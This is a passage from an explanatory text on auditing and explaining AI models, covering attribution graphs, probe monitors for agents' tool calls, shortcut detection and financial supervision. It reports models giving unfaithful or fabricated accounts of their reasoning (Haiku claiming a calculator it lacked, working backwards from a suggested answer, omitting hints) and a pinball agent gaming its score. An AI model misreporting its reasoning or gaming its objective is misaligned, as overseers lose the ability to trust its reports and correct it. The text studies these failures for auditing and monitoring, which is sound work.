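Here xₗ is the information that reaches the layer, and aₗ lists how active each internal feature is. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder learns the weights in the matrices E and D, and ŷₗ is its approximation of the MLP's output. The sum runs over all earlier layers because a feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one. Training reduces the squared difference between the approximation and the real output, and a penalty on activity keeps most features at zero.

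The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, whose errors build up from layer to layer. To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct this model by keeping the attention patterns from the original model's run and adding the missing part of each MLP's output as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

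### From the graph to a matrix

The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active internal features, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. The strength of an edge from an internal feature is the feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting it to the next node. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the strengths of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, much as the cells in a Shapley row add up to a score.

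Ameisen and colleagues turn this graph into an influence matrix, A, by taking the absolute value of each edge's weight and dividing it by the total for all edges entering the same node. The weights into each node then add up to 1. Each row of A represents a node that receives influence, and each column represents a node that sends it.

A simplified graph for the Dallas prompt has three nodes: the token "Dallas", the internal feature "Texas" and the output "Austin". Suppose the edge strengths are 4 from Dallas to Texas, 3 from Texas to Austin, and 1 directly from Dallas to Austin. Then A is as follows.

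| Receives influence | From Dallas | From Texas | From Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Austin | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

This matrix contains only direct influence. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along paths with two steps. Here there is only one such path, from Dallas through Texas to Austin, with a strength of 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. Higher powers of A cover longer paths, and adding up all the powers gives the matrix of total influence:

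B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand side lets a computer find the sum without listing the paths, and a real graph could have far too many to list.

| Receives influence | From Dallas | From Texas | From Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Austin | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Dallas now has an influence of 1 on Austin, three quarters of which passes through Texas. A token matrix could not have shown how much of the influence passes through Texas.

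If an error node supplies a fifth of the input to Texas, the cell from Dallas to Texas falls to 0.8. Dallas's total influence on Austin is then 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.85, and the error node's is 0.15. The graph's replacement score is the share of influence that comes from input tokens, which here is 0.85. A second measure, completeness, gives partial credit based on how much of the input to each important node the graph accounts for, which is 80% for Texas and 100% for Austin.

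Removing the minus signs hides whether a node supported or opposed the answer. If the direct edge from Dallas to Austin were −1 instead of 1, it would make "Austin" less likely, but A and B would be the same. This can matter in practice, because Lindsey and colleagues found an internal feature in the real Dallas graph that made the model less likely to write "Austin". A reader has to return to the original edges to see the direction of a node's effect.

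### What pruning and labelling leave out

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their total influence on the output, keep those that account for about 80% of it, and then remove weak edges. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They compared several thresholds on a prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym.

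| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person could study a pruned graph of 27 nodes in an afternoon, but it leaves out a large part of the explanation. An auditor will see only the pruned graph, so they should ask for its completeness score rather than the full graph's.

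The researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones. In the acronym example, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts become one group, because the acronym depends only on the word starting with D. Grouping makes the graph much easier to read, but it depends partly on judgement, and labels can be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they initially mistook a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. They could find the mistake because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can check a feature labelled "harmful request" that thoroughly.

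### Evidence that the graphs are faithful

The strictest test runs the replacement model without corrections and checks whether it predicts the same next token as the original. The 18-layer model did so on about 50% of prompts. To exclude easy cases, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure might be higher on ordinary text. Still, a replacement that differs from the original on about half of such prompts can't stand in for it in a safety case. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, still gives the figure of about 50%.

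The scores for individual graphs are higher because they count partial explanations. In one example, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph from simpler transcoders, which each imitate a single layer, had almost the same completeness score (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37.

These scores measure how much of the replacement model the graph explains. To test whether the original model works the same way, the researchers change a feature in the original and compare the effect with the graph's prediction. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", California's capital. This is good evidence that the original model uses the step through Texas,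 although the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

In a similar experiment, they told Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku chose visual disturbances. Its internal features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system, the other diagnosis in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues stress that this was a textbook case and that the result is no reason to trust the model without a medical expert.

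Ameisen and colleagues also suppressed every internal feature in turn over 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby steps than for long chains of steps.

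Some of these experiments are easier to pass than they look. The direct effect of one internal feature on another is almost certain to appear, because the experiment keeps attention fixed and uses the same weights as the graph. The later effects are the real test. For some experiments, the researchers chose the layers where the intervention had the largest effect. They also often had to push a feature well below zero, to values it would not normally take, before the answer changed. Those results call for a further test with realistic values.

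### Prompts the method can't explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. For a mission-critical system, this success rate is probably more useful than any of the scores, since an accident investigator can't choose which output to explain.

Attention causes many of the failures. The graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Given three options for the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph attributed this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified the date. The same problem could arise at a plant that used a language model to pick one of several listed repairs.

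Error nodes can also hide the explanation. Haiku refused a malware request disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to those words. Unusual text is hard for the transcoder because it differs from the training data. Logs written during an emergency might be unusual in the same way.

A third problem is that the graphs normally contain only active features, but a model may give an answer because a feature stayed inactive. Haiku has features that make it decline questions it can't answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model invented a fact, an investigator would have to work out that these features should have been active, for example by comparing the prompt with a similar one about an unknown name.

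### Replications and later work

Testing these claims requires access to a model's internal numbers, which customers of commercial models seldom have. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of models with public weights. Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode, along with Anthropic's own staff, have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring internal features. This support is broader than one company could provide.

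*CLT-Forge* (2026) describes another open program, tested on GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. Training the Llama transcoder took 17 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. The computing required rises quickly with model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 processor-hours for a model with nine billion parameters, and a supplier who retrained the model might have to repeat that work.

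*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how closely a transcoder copies the MLPs' outputs) from replacement (how closely the whole replacement model behaves like the original). Despite its name, the replacement score measures reconstruction, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the replacement model would give the same answer 80% of the time. A buyer should also ask for the share of matching predictions. The paper's subtitle suggests that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, some may be closer to the network's ordinary neurons than their labels suggest.

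### Reasons the model writes itself

A much easier way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An operator can read either without special training. But the model produces both like any other text, one token at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe how it reached the answer.

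Lindsey and colleagues, for example, asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Its attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method and it does lead to 95, so Haiku's explanation is a justification in ISO/IEC's sense, but it doesn't match the method shown in the graph.

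Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but learned to add by a separate process. If they are right, written reasons will tend to resemble what a competent person would write, so they will seem plausible whether or not they are faithful.

The same researchers compared three chains of thought in more detail. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it did use the square root of 64, as it had written. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers note that the graph could have missed one.

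In the third case, the prompt asked the model to compute the same cosine and then multiply it by 5, but added that a person had worked out the answer and got 4. The graph showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division made 0.8 less likely.

This case also suggests a test that requires no access to the network's internals. An auditor can change a cue, see whether the answer changes to match, and check whether the written reasons mention the cue. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to match it, but in the square-root problem a different suggestion did not change the result.

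Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer models may have quite different rates, so an organisation has to measure the rate for the version it uses.

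At the plant, an engineer could add a line to a maintenance log saying that the shift manager expects the gearbox to pass inspection. If the recommendation changes from "stop" to "keep running" while the written reasons discuss only vibration and oil, the reasons omit the cause of the change. A mention of the manager would be weaker evidence of faithfulness, since the model might mention the line without relying on it. Training can also teach a model to leave a motive out of its written reasons, so a cue may have had an effect even if the reasons don't mention it.

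Written reasons are sometimes right. In the preeclampsia case, Haiku's explanation that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia agreed with the graph. In a less clear case, the model recommended asking a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain, and gave a detailed rationale that listed several heart conditions. The graph contained features for heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, but his symptoms only weakly influenced the features for acute coronary syndrome. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses, and a doctor who read only the rationale would have had no reason to doubt that it had.

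Written reasons are still useful because operators can check them. If a model writes that it recommended a stop because vibration was above the limit, the operator can look up the reading and the limit. That check can show whether the recommendation is sound, even if the model reached it some other way.

### Monitoring an agent before it acts

Reading a full attribution graph takes too long for someone who has to approve an action within seconds. Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, quantitative analysts at the bank Barclays, have proposed a quicker way to use internal features. Their method monitors agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps and can call external tools, for example to look up a share price or place a trade. In October 2026, they discussed monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat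 on AI explainability*, a podcast presented by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026).

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) proposed such techniques for language models in finance generally. A second paper with the same main title (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) presents the monitoring method. Just before each action, the monitor reads the model's internal state from several layers and averages it over the last 32 tokens. A sparse autoencoder then breaks this state down into internal features. The autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it describes a layer's state instead of imitating its computation.

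Two simple classifiers, called probes, use these features. One estimates whether the next step needs a tool, and the other whether the tool call would carry low, medium or high risk. The first computes

p(tool needed) = σ(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)

where zᵢ is the activity of internal feature i, wᵢ is its weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. An auditor could write each product wᵢzᵢ in a cell and get a contribution matrix with one row per step and one column per internal feature. The row would exactly describe the probe's calculation. It would not describe how the agent decided what to do.

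Tatsat and Shater tested the method on two models with public weights, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using a public data set of agents' tool calls. The first probe correctly predicted whether a step needed a tool in 75.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. The risk probe was correct in 90.3% and 88.5% of cases, respectively. However, accuracy is a poor guide here, as the detailed results for GPT-OSS show.

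| Actual risk | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 | 40 | 18 |
| Medium | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| High | 17 | 3 | 49 |

Of all the calls, 88.8% were low-risk, so a monitor that rated every call "low" would have been right that often without catching any high-risk ones. The probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, or 71%, and rated 17 of the other 20 as low. That makes it useful as an extra warning, but a bank couldn't rely on it alone to block harmful transactions. The risk categories are also rough because the researchers assigned them from keywords. For instance, a search counts as low risk and sending an email as high.

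Probes that read the internal state directly, without the sparse autoencoder, were more accurate on the same data, reaching 81.8% and 81.0% for tool need and 94.0% and 96.3% for risk. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this but prefer the less accurate version because someone can inspect which features led to a warning. Whether that is worth losing several percentage points of accuracy depends on how informative the features are. For Gemma, the top risk features concern passwords, logins and accounts, which makes sense. For GPT-OSS, they include "motivation / overcoming challenges", and one of Gemma's top features for tool need is "punctuation, numbers, list sequences". It's hard to see what an investigator would learn from those. A bank could run both versions, using the more accurate one to raise alarms and the other to help investigate them.

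To check whether the top features mattered, the researchers set them to zero and ran the first probe again. Removing ten features changed the probe's decision in four of ten steps for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed it in only one of ten for Gemma. These samples are small, and Tatsat and Shater say that the experiment tests the monitor. Showing that the features control the agent would require changing them while the agent was choosing its action, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California.

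The monitor showed the most promise at catching missed tool calls. When the researchers replayed 760 episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. An agent can do real damage by answering from memory when it should have looked up today's price, and an ordinary log of tool calls would have no entry for the missing step.

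The probes performed less evenly on a second benchmark, where the researchers used them without retraining or adjustment. The first probe still correctly judged whether a tool was needed in 87.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma, but the risk probe's accuracy fell below 50% for both models. In one simulated trading session, the risk probe rated all five steps as high-risk, correctly for placing an order but wrongly for looking up the order's details and checking the account. A trader who received an alarm at every step would soon stop reading them, so a bank would have to recalibrate the monitor on its own tools before using it.

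## How auditors use explanations

An auditor usually has weeks and asks about the model as a whole, while a trader who receives an alarm has seconds to act on it. Auditors commonly worry that the model relies on a shortcut, also called a spurious signal, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training records but has no meaningful connection to it, like the snow behind the wolves. Ordinary accuracy tests often miss shortcuts, as they did with the newsgroup classifier.

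### An audit from question to finding

Suppose a company with 2,000 gearboxes buys a new failure model trained on the company's own maintenance records. The model receives about thirty features, including the logging interval, which is the time between stored readings and is an hour for most gearboxes. The auditor wants to know whether the model relies on anything that isn't a sign of a gearbox's condition. Before looking at any explanations, the auditor goes through the features with an engineer and writes down which ones should matter, because people can usually think of a reason for a feature's contribution once they have seen it.

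The auditor then chooses 500 gearboxes: 300 at random, 100 with scores close to the stopping threshold, and 100 that failed or caused false alarms. As in the earlier test of the age column, 300 random cases will probably include at least one example of any pattern that affects 1% of gearboxes. The other 200 are cases where a mistake would have serious consequences.

An auditor who can run the model should compute the contribution matrix directly, using a reference input that the company's engineers choose. Otherwise, the auditor has to request the matrix from the supplier, along with the model's outputs for some altered cases to check it against.

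In this invented example, the logging interval has an average contribution of 0.02, near the bottom of the ranking, but its largest contribution is 0.35. When the auditor groups similar rows, the logging interval contributes more than vibration in a cluster of 40 gearboxes, all of which log every minute.

To test this, the auditor changes the logging interval to an hour for those 40 gearboxes, keeps everything else the same and reruns the model. The decision changes from "stop" to "keep running" for 31 of them. In the opposite test, the auditor sets the interval to a minute for 200 healthy gearboxes, and the model returns "stop" for 90 of them. An engineer then explains that staff switch a gearbox to frequent logging when they already suspect a fault. The model has partly learned to rely on those suspicions, so it is least useful for faults that nobody has noticed.

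The auditor used the matrix to decide where to look, but the evidence for the finding comes from the reruns. The audit file should contain the rerun results, the list of cases and how the auditor chose them, as well as the model version, the reference input and the other settings used to produce the matrix. When the supplier delivers a corrected model, the auditor can repeat the tests on the same gearboxes.

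### Clustering explanations

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar audit of two image classifiers, a neural network and a model that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both were highly accurate on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. But for many horse pictures, the older model's explanations highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

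The researchers confirmed the shortcut by altering pictures. Cutting out the tag made the older model much less confident that a picture showed a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

Inspecting explanations one at a time takes too long for a large collection, so Lapuschkin's team developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It works as follows:

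1. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes a map for each picture, showing how much each pixel contributed to the output.
2. The program shrinks all the maps to the same small size, so that each one becomes a row of a contribution matrix.
3. Spectral clustering links similar maps into a network and calculates a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the links.
4. A large jump between two successive eigenvalues indicates how many separate groups there are. If the series begins 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.4, the maps form three fairly distinct groups.
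5. A person looks at the groups and decides what the maps in each have in common.

SpRAy found four groups among the older model's horse pictures. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, one of portrait pictures and one of landscape pictures, it relied on the source tag.

With SpRAy, the researchers also found a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 object classes by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the edges of the others. In pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

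A separate group of explanations doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, as the rays in the plot of cancer pathology reports showed. Hurdles are a reasonable clue of a horse in a photo archive but a poor one for a system that has to find stray horses on a road. Clustering can miss a shortcut that the model uses in every case, because there is no second strategy to separate it from. Lapuschkin and colleagues present selected examples rather than a detection rate, so their results don't show how often SpRAy misses a shortcut.

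An auditor can also learn from a feature that has no weight when it should have some. The same researchers examined a neural network that had learned to play a pinball video game better than people do. Its maps showed no weight on the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they saw that the network scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over the same switch, which the score alone would not have revealed. A real pinball machine would probably have registered a tilt and ended the game.

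### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The source tag was easy to recognise once the maps highlighted it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help an examiner who has no particular shortcut in mind. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut in one class of each training set: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other pictures changed the model's answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as clean if this happened less than 10% of the time.

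The researchers tested three types of explanation. Feature attribution scores how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, such as "hospital tag". Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

Attribution worked fairly well when the examiner knew about the tag and chose pictures that contained it. For the hand X-rays, the explanations' similarity to the correct one ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the examiner knew about it.

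When the pictures did not contain the shortcut, explanations did not reliably show that the model depended on it. This is expected for a tag, since an explanation can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The gearbox auditor could have the same problem. If none of the 500 gearboxes had logged every minute and the reference was hourly logging, the Shapley values in that column would all have been zero.

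Attribution methods also produced false alarms, often highlighting the tag in pictures that contained it even when a clean model ignored it. For the dog photographs, these misleading explanations had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the correct explanation for a model that relies on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test whether the model relies on it, but does not establish that it does.

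Adebayo's team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table shows the median ratings for a model that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
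| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, an attribution method | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had been warned and saw concept activations clearly rejected the model. The explanations may have raised some doubts among the others, since participants who saw no explanations gave the model a 4, but a median of 3 would not stop a hospital from buying the classifier. Unwarned participants who saw training examples also gave a clean model a 3, so their 3 for this model is poor evidence that they noticed the shortcut.

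*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to measure this ability across different types of explanation. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. A researcher who has both a clean model and a faulty one can use a measurable difference between their explanations, but an auditor usually has only one model and doesn't know whether it is faulty.

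These experiments used images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to data such as time series. An unexpected column in a table of thirty named features is probably easier to notice than a slight blur in a photograph. But some shortcuts have no column of their own. If one site's vibration sensors round their readings to whole numbers and that site has more failures, the model could learn to recognise the rounding, and the matrix would show the effect under vibration.

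An auditor is more likely to find shortcuts by asking the people who collected the data how they did it, and by making sure that every suspected shortcut occurs in some of the chosen cases. The fake-sensor test described earlier also helps, because it shows whether the explanation method can find a known shortcut in this kind of data.

### How many queries an audit takes

Some suppliers keep a model confidential and only answer an auditor's queries, which are cases the supplier runs through the model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows when explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, meaning that changing this feature alone can change the decision.

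Without explanations, the auditor can send random pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. The number of pairs needed is about

(1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

Here ε is the share of pairs for which the decision changes, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing them all. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 300 pairs, or 600 queries. Random testing works for any type of model.

For a linear classifier, one query can be enough if the answer comes with a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest case that would get a different decision. Suppose a model stops a gearbox when 3v + 4t is above 50, where v and t are vibration and oil temperature on scales from 0 to 10. The auditor asks about a gearbox with v = 10 and t = 10, which scores 70. The closest case the model would let run is v = 7.6 and t = 6.8, which scores exactly 50.

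Vibration has fallen by 2.4 and temperature by 3.2, the same 3 to 4 ratio as the model's weights. The shortest route to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. The gearbox's age is the same in both cases, so its weight must be zero.

The proof depends on the counterfactual being the closest case in straight-line distance. An operator may prefer an explanation that changes as few features as possible, but an unchanged age proves nothing there.

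Yadav and colleagues studied two other types of explanation. The first, an anchor, is a region around a case in which the decision stays the same. The second, used for decision trees, is the path of tests that led to the decision.

| Model and explanation | Queries in the worst case | Result in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, closest counterfactual | 1 | not needed |
| Linear classifier, anchor | about as many as without explanations | less than half as many for data on incomes |
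| Decision tree, path | grows with the number of nodes | 54 on average for a credit tree with 1,030 nodes |

In the worst case, anchors are useless because a region that stretches away from the decision boundary adds nothing to what the auditor already knows, but typical anchors were more helpful. For the credit tree, random testing needed 905 queries on average, about 17 times as many as the method that used paths. The paths show which features the tree tests, so the auditor can alter a case to reach a branch not yet seen. Finding age on a path doesn't prove that the decision depends on it, because a tree may test age and then give the same answer either way. Rerunning the case with a different age would show whether the answer changes.

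The results cover only linear classifiers and single decision trees, and they assume that the auditor knows which type the model is and that the supplier is truthful. If the supplier might give correct decisions but false explanations, the auditor has to check the explanations too, which can take more testing than the explanations save. Checking an anchor's claimed accuracy to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 samples by the bound in *XAudit*. Random testing could detect a feature that matters in 1% of pairs with about 300 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use random testing without explanations when a supplier is likely to lie.

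### When the supplier has an interest in the answer

A supplier's explanations can be a problem even if the supplier doesn't lie. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants the model to work well, from adversarial ones, where the parties' interests conflict. An engineer debugging a company's own model is in a cooperative setting, while a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue is in an adversarial one and has a reason to prefer explanations that are hard to contest.

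Bordt's team argues that a complicated model seldom has a single true reason for an output, so whoever explains the output can choose among many defensible explanations. In a public data set on German borrowers, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. For a typical borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that made the same decision. On a data set about diabetes, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. People can also manipulate explanations, and an outsider may be unable to tell.

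Gearbox 1 from the original example shows why such explanations can't settle a dispute. Suppose the gearbox breaks down, and the plant and the supplier disagree about whether the model responded to the hot oil. Each side can present a correct matrix that supports its case by choosing a different reference input. Someone has to run the model with cool oil to answer the question.

Bordt and colleagues recommend something close to this. An examiner needs to be able to query the model even to check whether an explanation is consistent with it. In their view, once the examiner can do this, the supplier's explanations are useless, because the examiner can test the decisions directly. For example, an examiner who suspects a lender of discrimination could send the model a set of applications and compare its decisions for different groups.

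The argument is convincing against explanations that the interested party supplies, but weaker against explanations in general. Direct tests need a hypothesis, and nobody would have thought to test the padding around pictures of aeroplanes if SpRAy had not revealed it. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them.

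One remedy is for the auditor to choose the method, the reference and the cases, preferably before anyone has seen the results. This prevents the supplier from selecting a favourable explanation, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. The auditor's choice of reference is also a judgement, so the audit file should give the reasons for it.

An auditor who has the source code and training data can check how the supplier computed the explanations and can retrain the model with other settings. In the logging example, the auditor might find from the training data that frequent logging began only after engineers had reported a suspected fault. Bordt and colleagues warn that this takes many people and may be impossible in practice for a system built by a large team. Even with full access, an auditor would find it hard to prove that a supplier should have chosen one accurate model over another.

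Neither remedy helps if the supplier answers the auditor's queries with a different model from the one in service. Yadav and colleagues point out that an auditor who sees only the answers can't detect this. They suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. These could keep a model confidential during an audit, but they leave this to future work.

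In principle, a supplier could use such a proof to show that an output or a Shapley value came from a particular registered model. Someone would still have to confirm that the plant was running that model. The proof also wouldn't show that the reference was sensible or that the model was free of shortcuts.

Bordt and colleagues see only one solution for people who are unwilling to leave the supplier any discretion, which is to forbid black-box models and use readable ones. This agrees with Rudin's conclusion, but they know of no research on how well readable models resist manipulation in adversarial settings.

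### What financial supervisors ask for

Banks have long had to validate their models, and financial supervisors have written more detailed rules on this than most other regulators. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviews these rules for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. It reports that only a few national authorities had issued guidelines on model risk, and that many of these never mention explainability. But most of the guidelines require people independent of the developers to check that a model is conceptually sound, which is hard to do if nobody can explain the model.

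| Authority | Document | A provision that affects explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, OSFI | draft Guideline E-23, November 2023 | validation should ensure that relevant stakeholders can understand the model |
| Japan, FSA | principles, November 2021 | for third-party models, validation may rely on the best available information |
| United Arab Emirates, central bank | standards, November 2022 | a third-party model that the firm doesn't fully understand is not fit for purpose |
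| United Kingdom, PRA | principles, May 2023 | a lack of explainability makes a model count as more complex |
| United States, Federal Reserve and OCC | guidance, April 2011 | staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions if outputs don't make sense |

The provisions on third-party models differ most. A bank in the Emirates would have to reject a model that a Japanese bank could validate as far as the supplier's information allowed. The difference matters because banks rarely build large language models themselves. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties.

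The same survey found that feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used explanation methods among UK financial firms. Both produce the kind of evidence found in a contribution matrix. However, widespread use doesn't show that firms test the results. *Managing explanations* lists inaccuracy, instability and misleading plausibility among the limitations of such methods.

Despite these limitations, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't recommend banning models that are hard to explain. They suggest that supervisors could require more explanation for riskier uses, several explanation methods instead of one, and a justification for choosing a complex model over a simpler one. They would also let banks use some models that fall short of the explainability standard if the shortfall is limited, the model performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, and the bank adds safeguards.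 These could include frequent tests of whether outputs are repeatable, human oversight, and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme situations.

For calculating how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter minimum for the results. The minimum limits the damage if the model underestimates a risk, whether or not anybody can explain why it did. This is a sensible way to deal with an imperfect explanation when the harm can be measured in money, but it is harder to apply to a power station, where capital reserves can't make up for an explosion.

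The waiver depends on evidence that the complex model is better, but that evidence can be misleading. In the logging example, a shortcut raises accuracy on the company's records, so the faulty model could appear to qualify for the waiver. A bank that wants a waiver should therefore have to look for shortcuts before it compares accuracy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues ask for comparisons in scenarios with substantially different inputs, which would help if the scenarios broke the link between the shortcut and the outcome.

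On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced the 2011 document with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to an analysis by the consultancy Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, development, validation and monitoring remain central, but the emphasis is now on the risk each model poses.

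The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. It still covers other AI models, so it would apply to a large set of decision trees that a bank uses to score loans, but not to the agents that Tatsat and Shater want to monitor. American banks therefore have to work out their own standard for the systems whose explanation methods are least settled. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026) says that the agencies plan to request information on generative and agentic AI.

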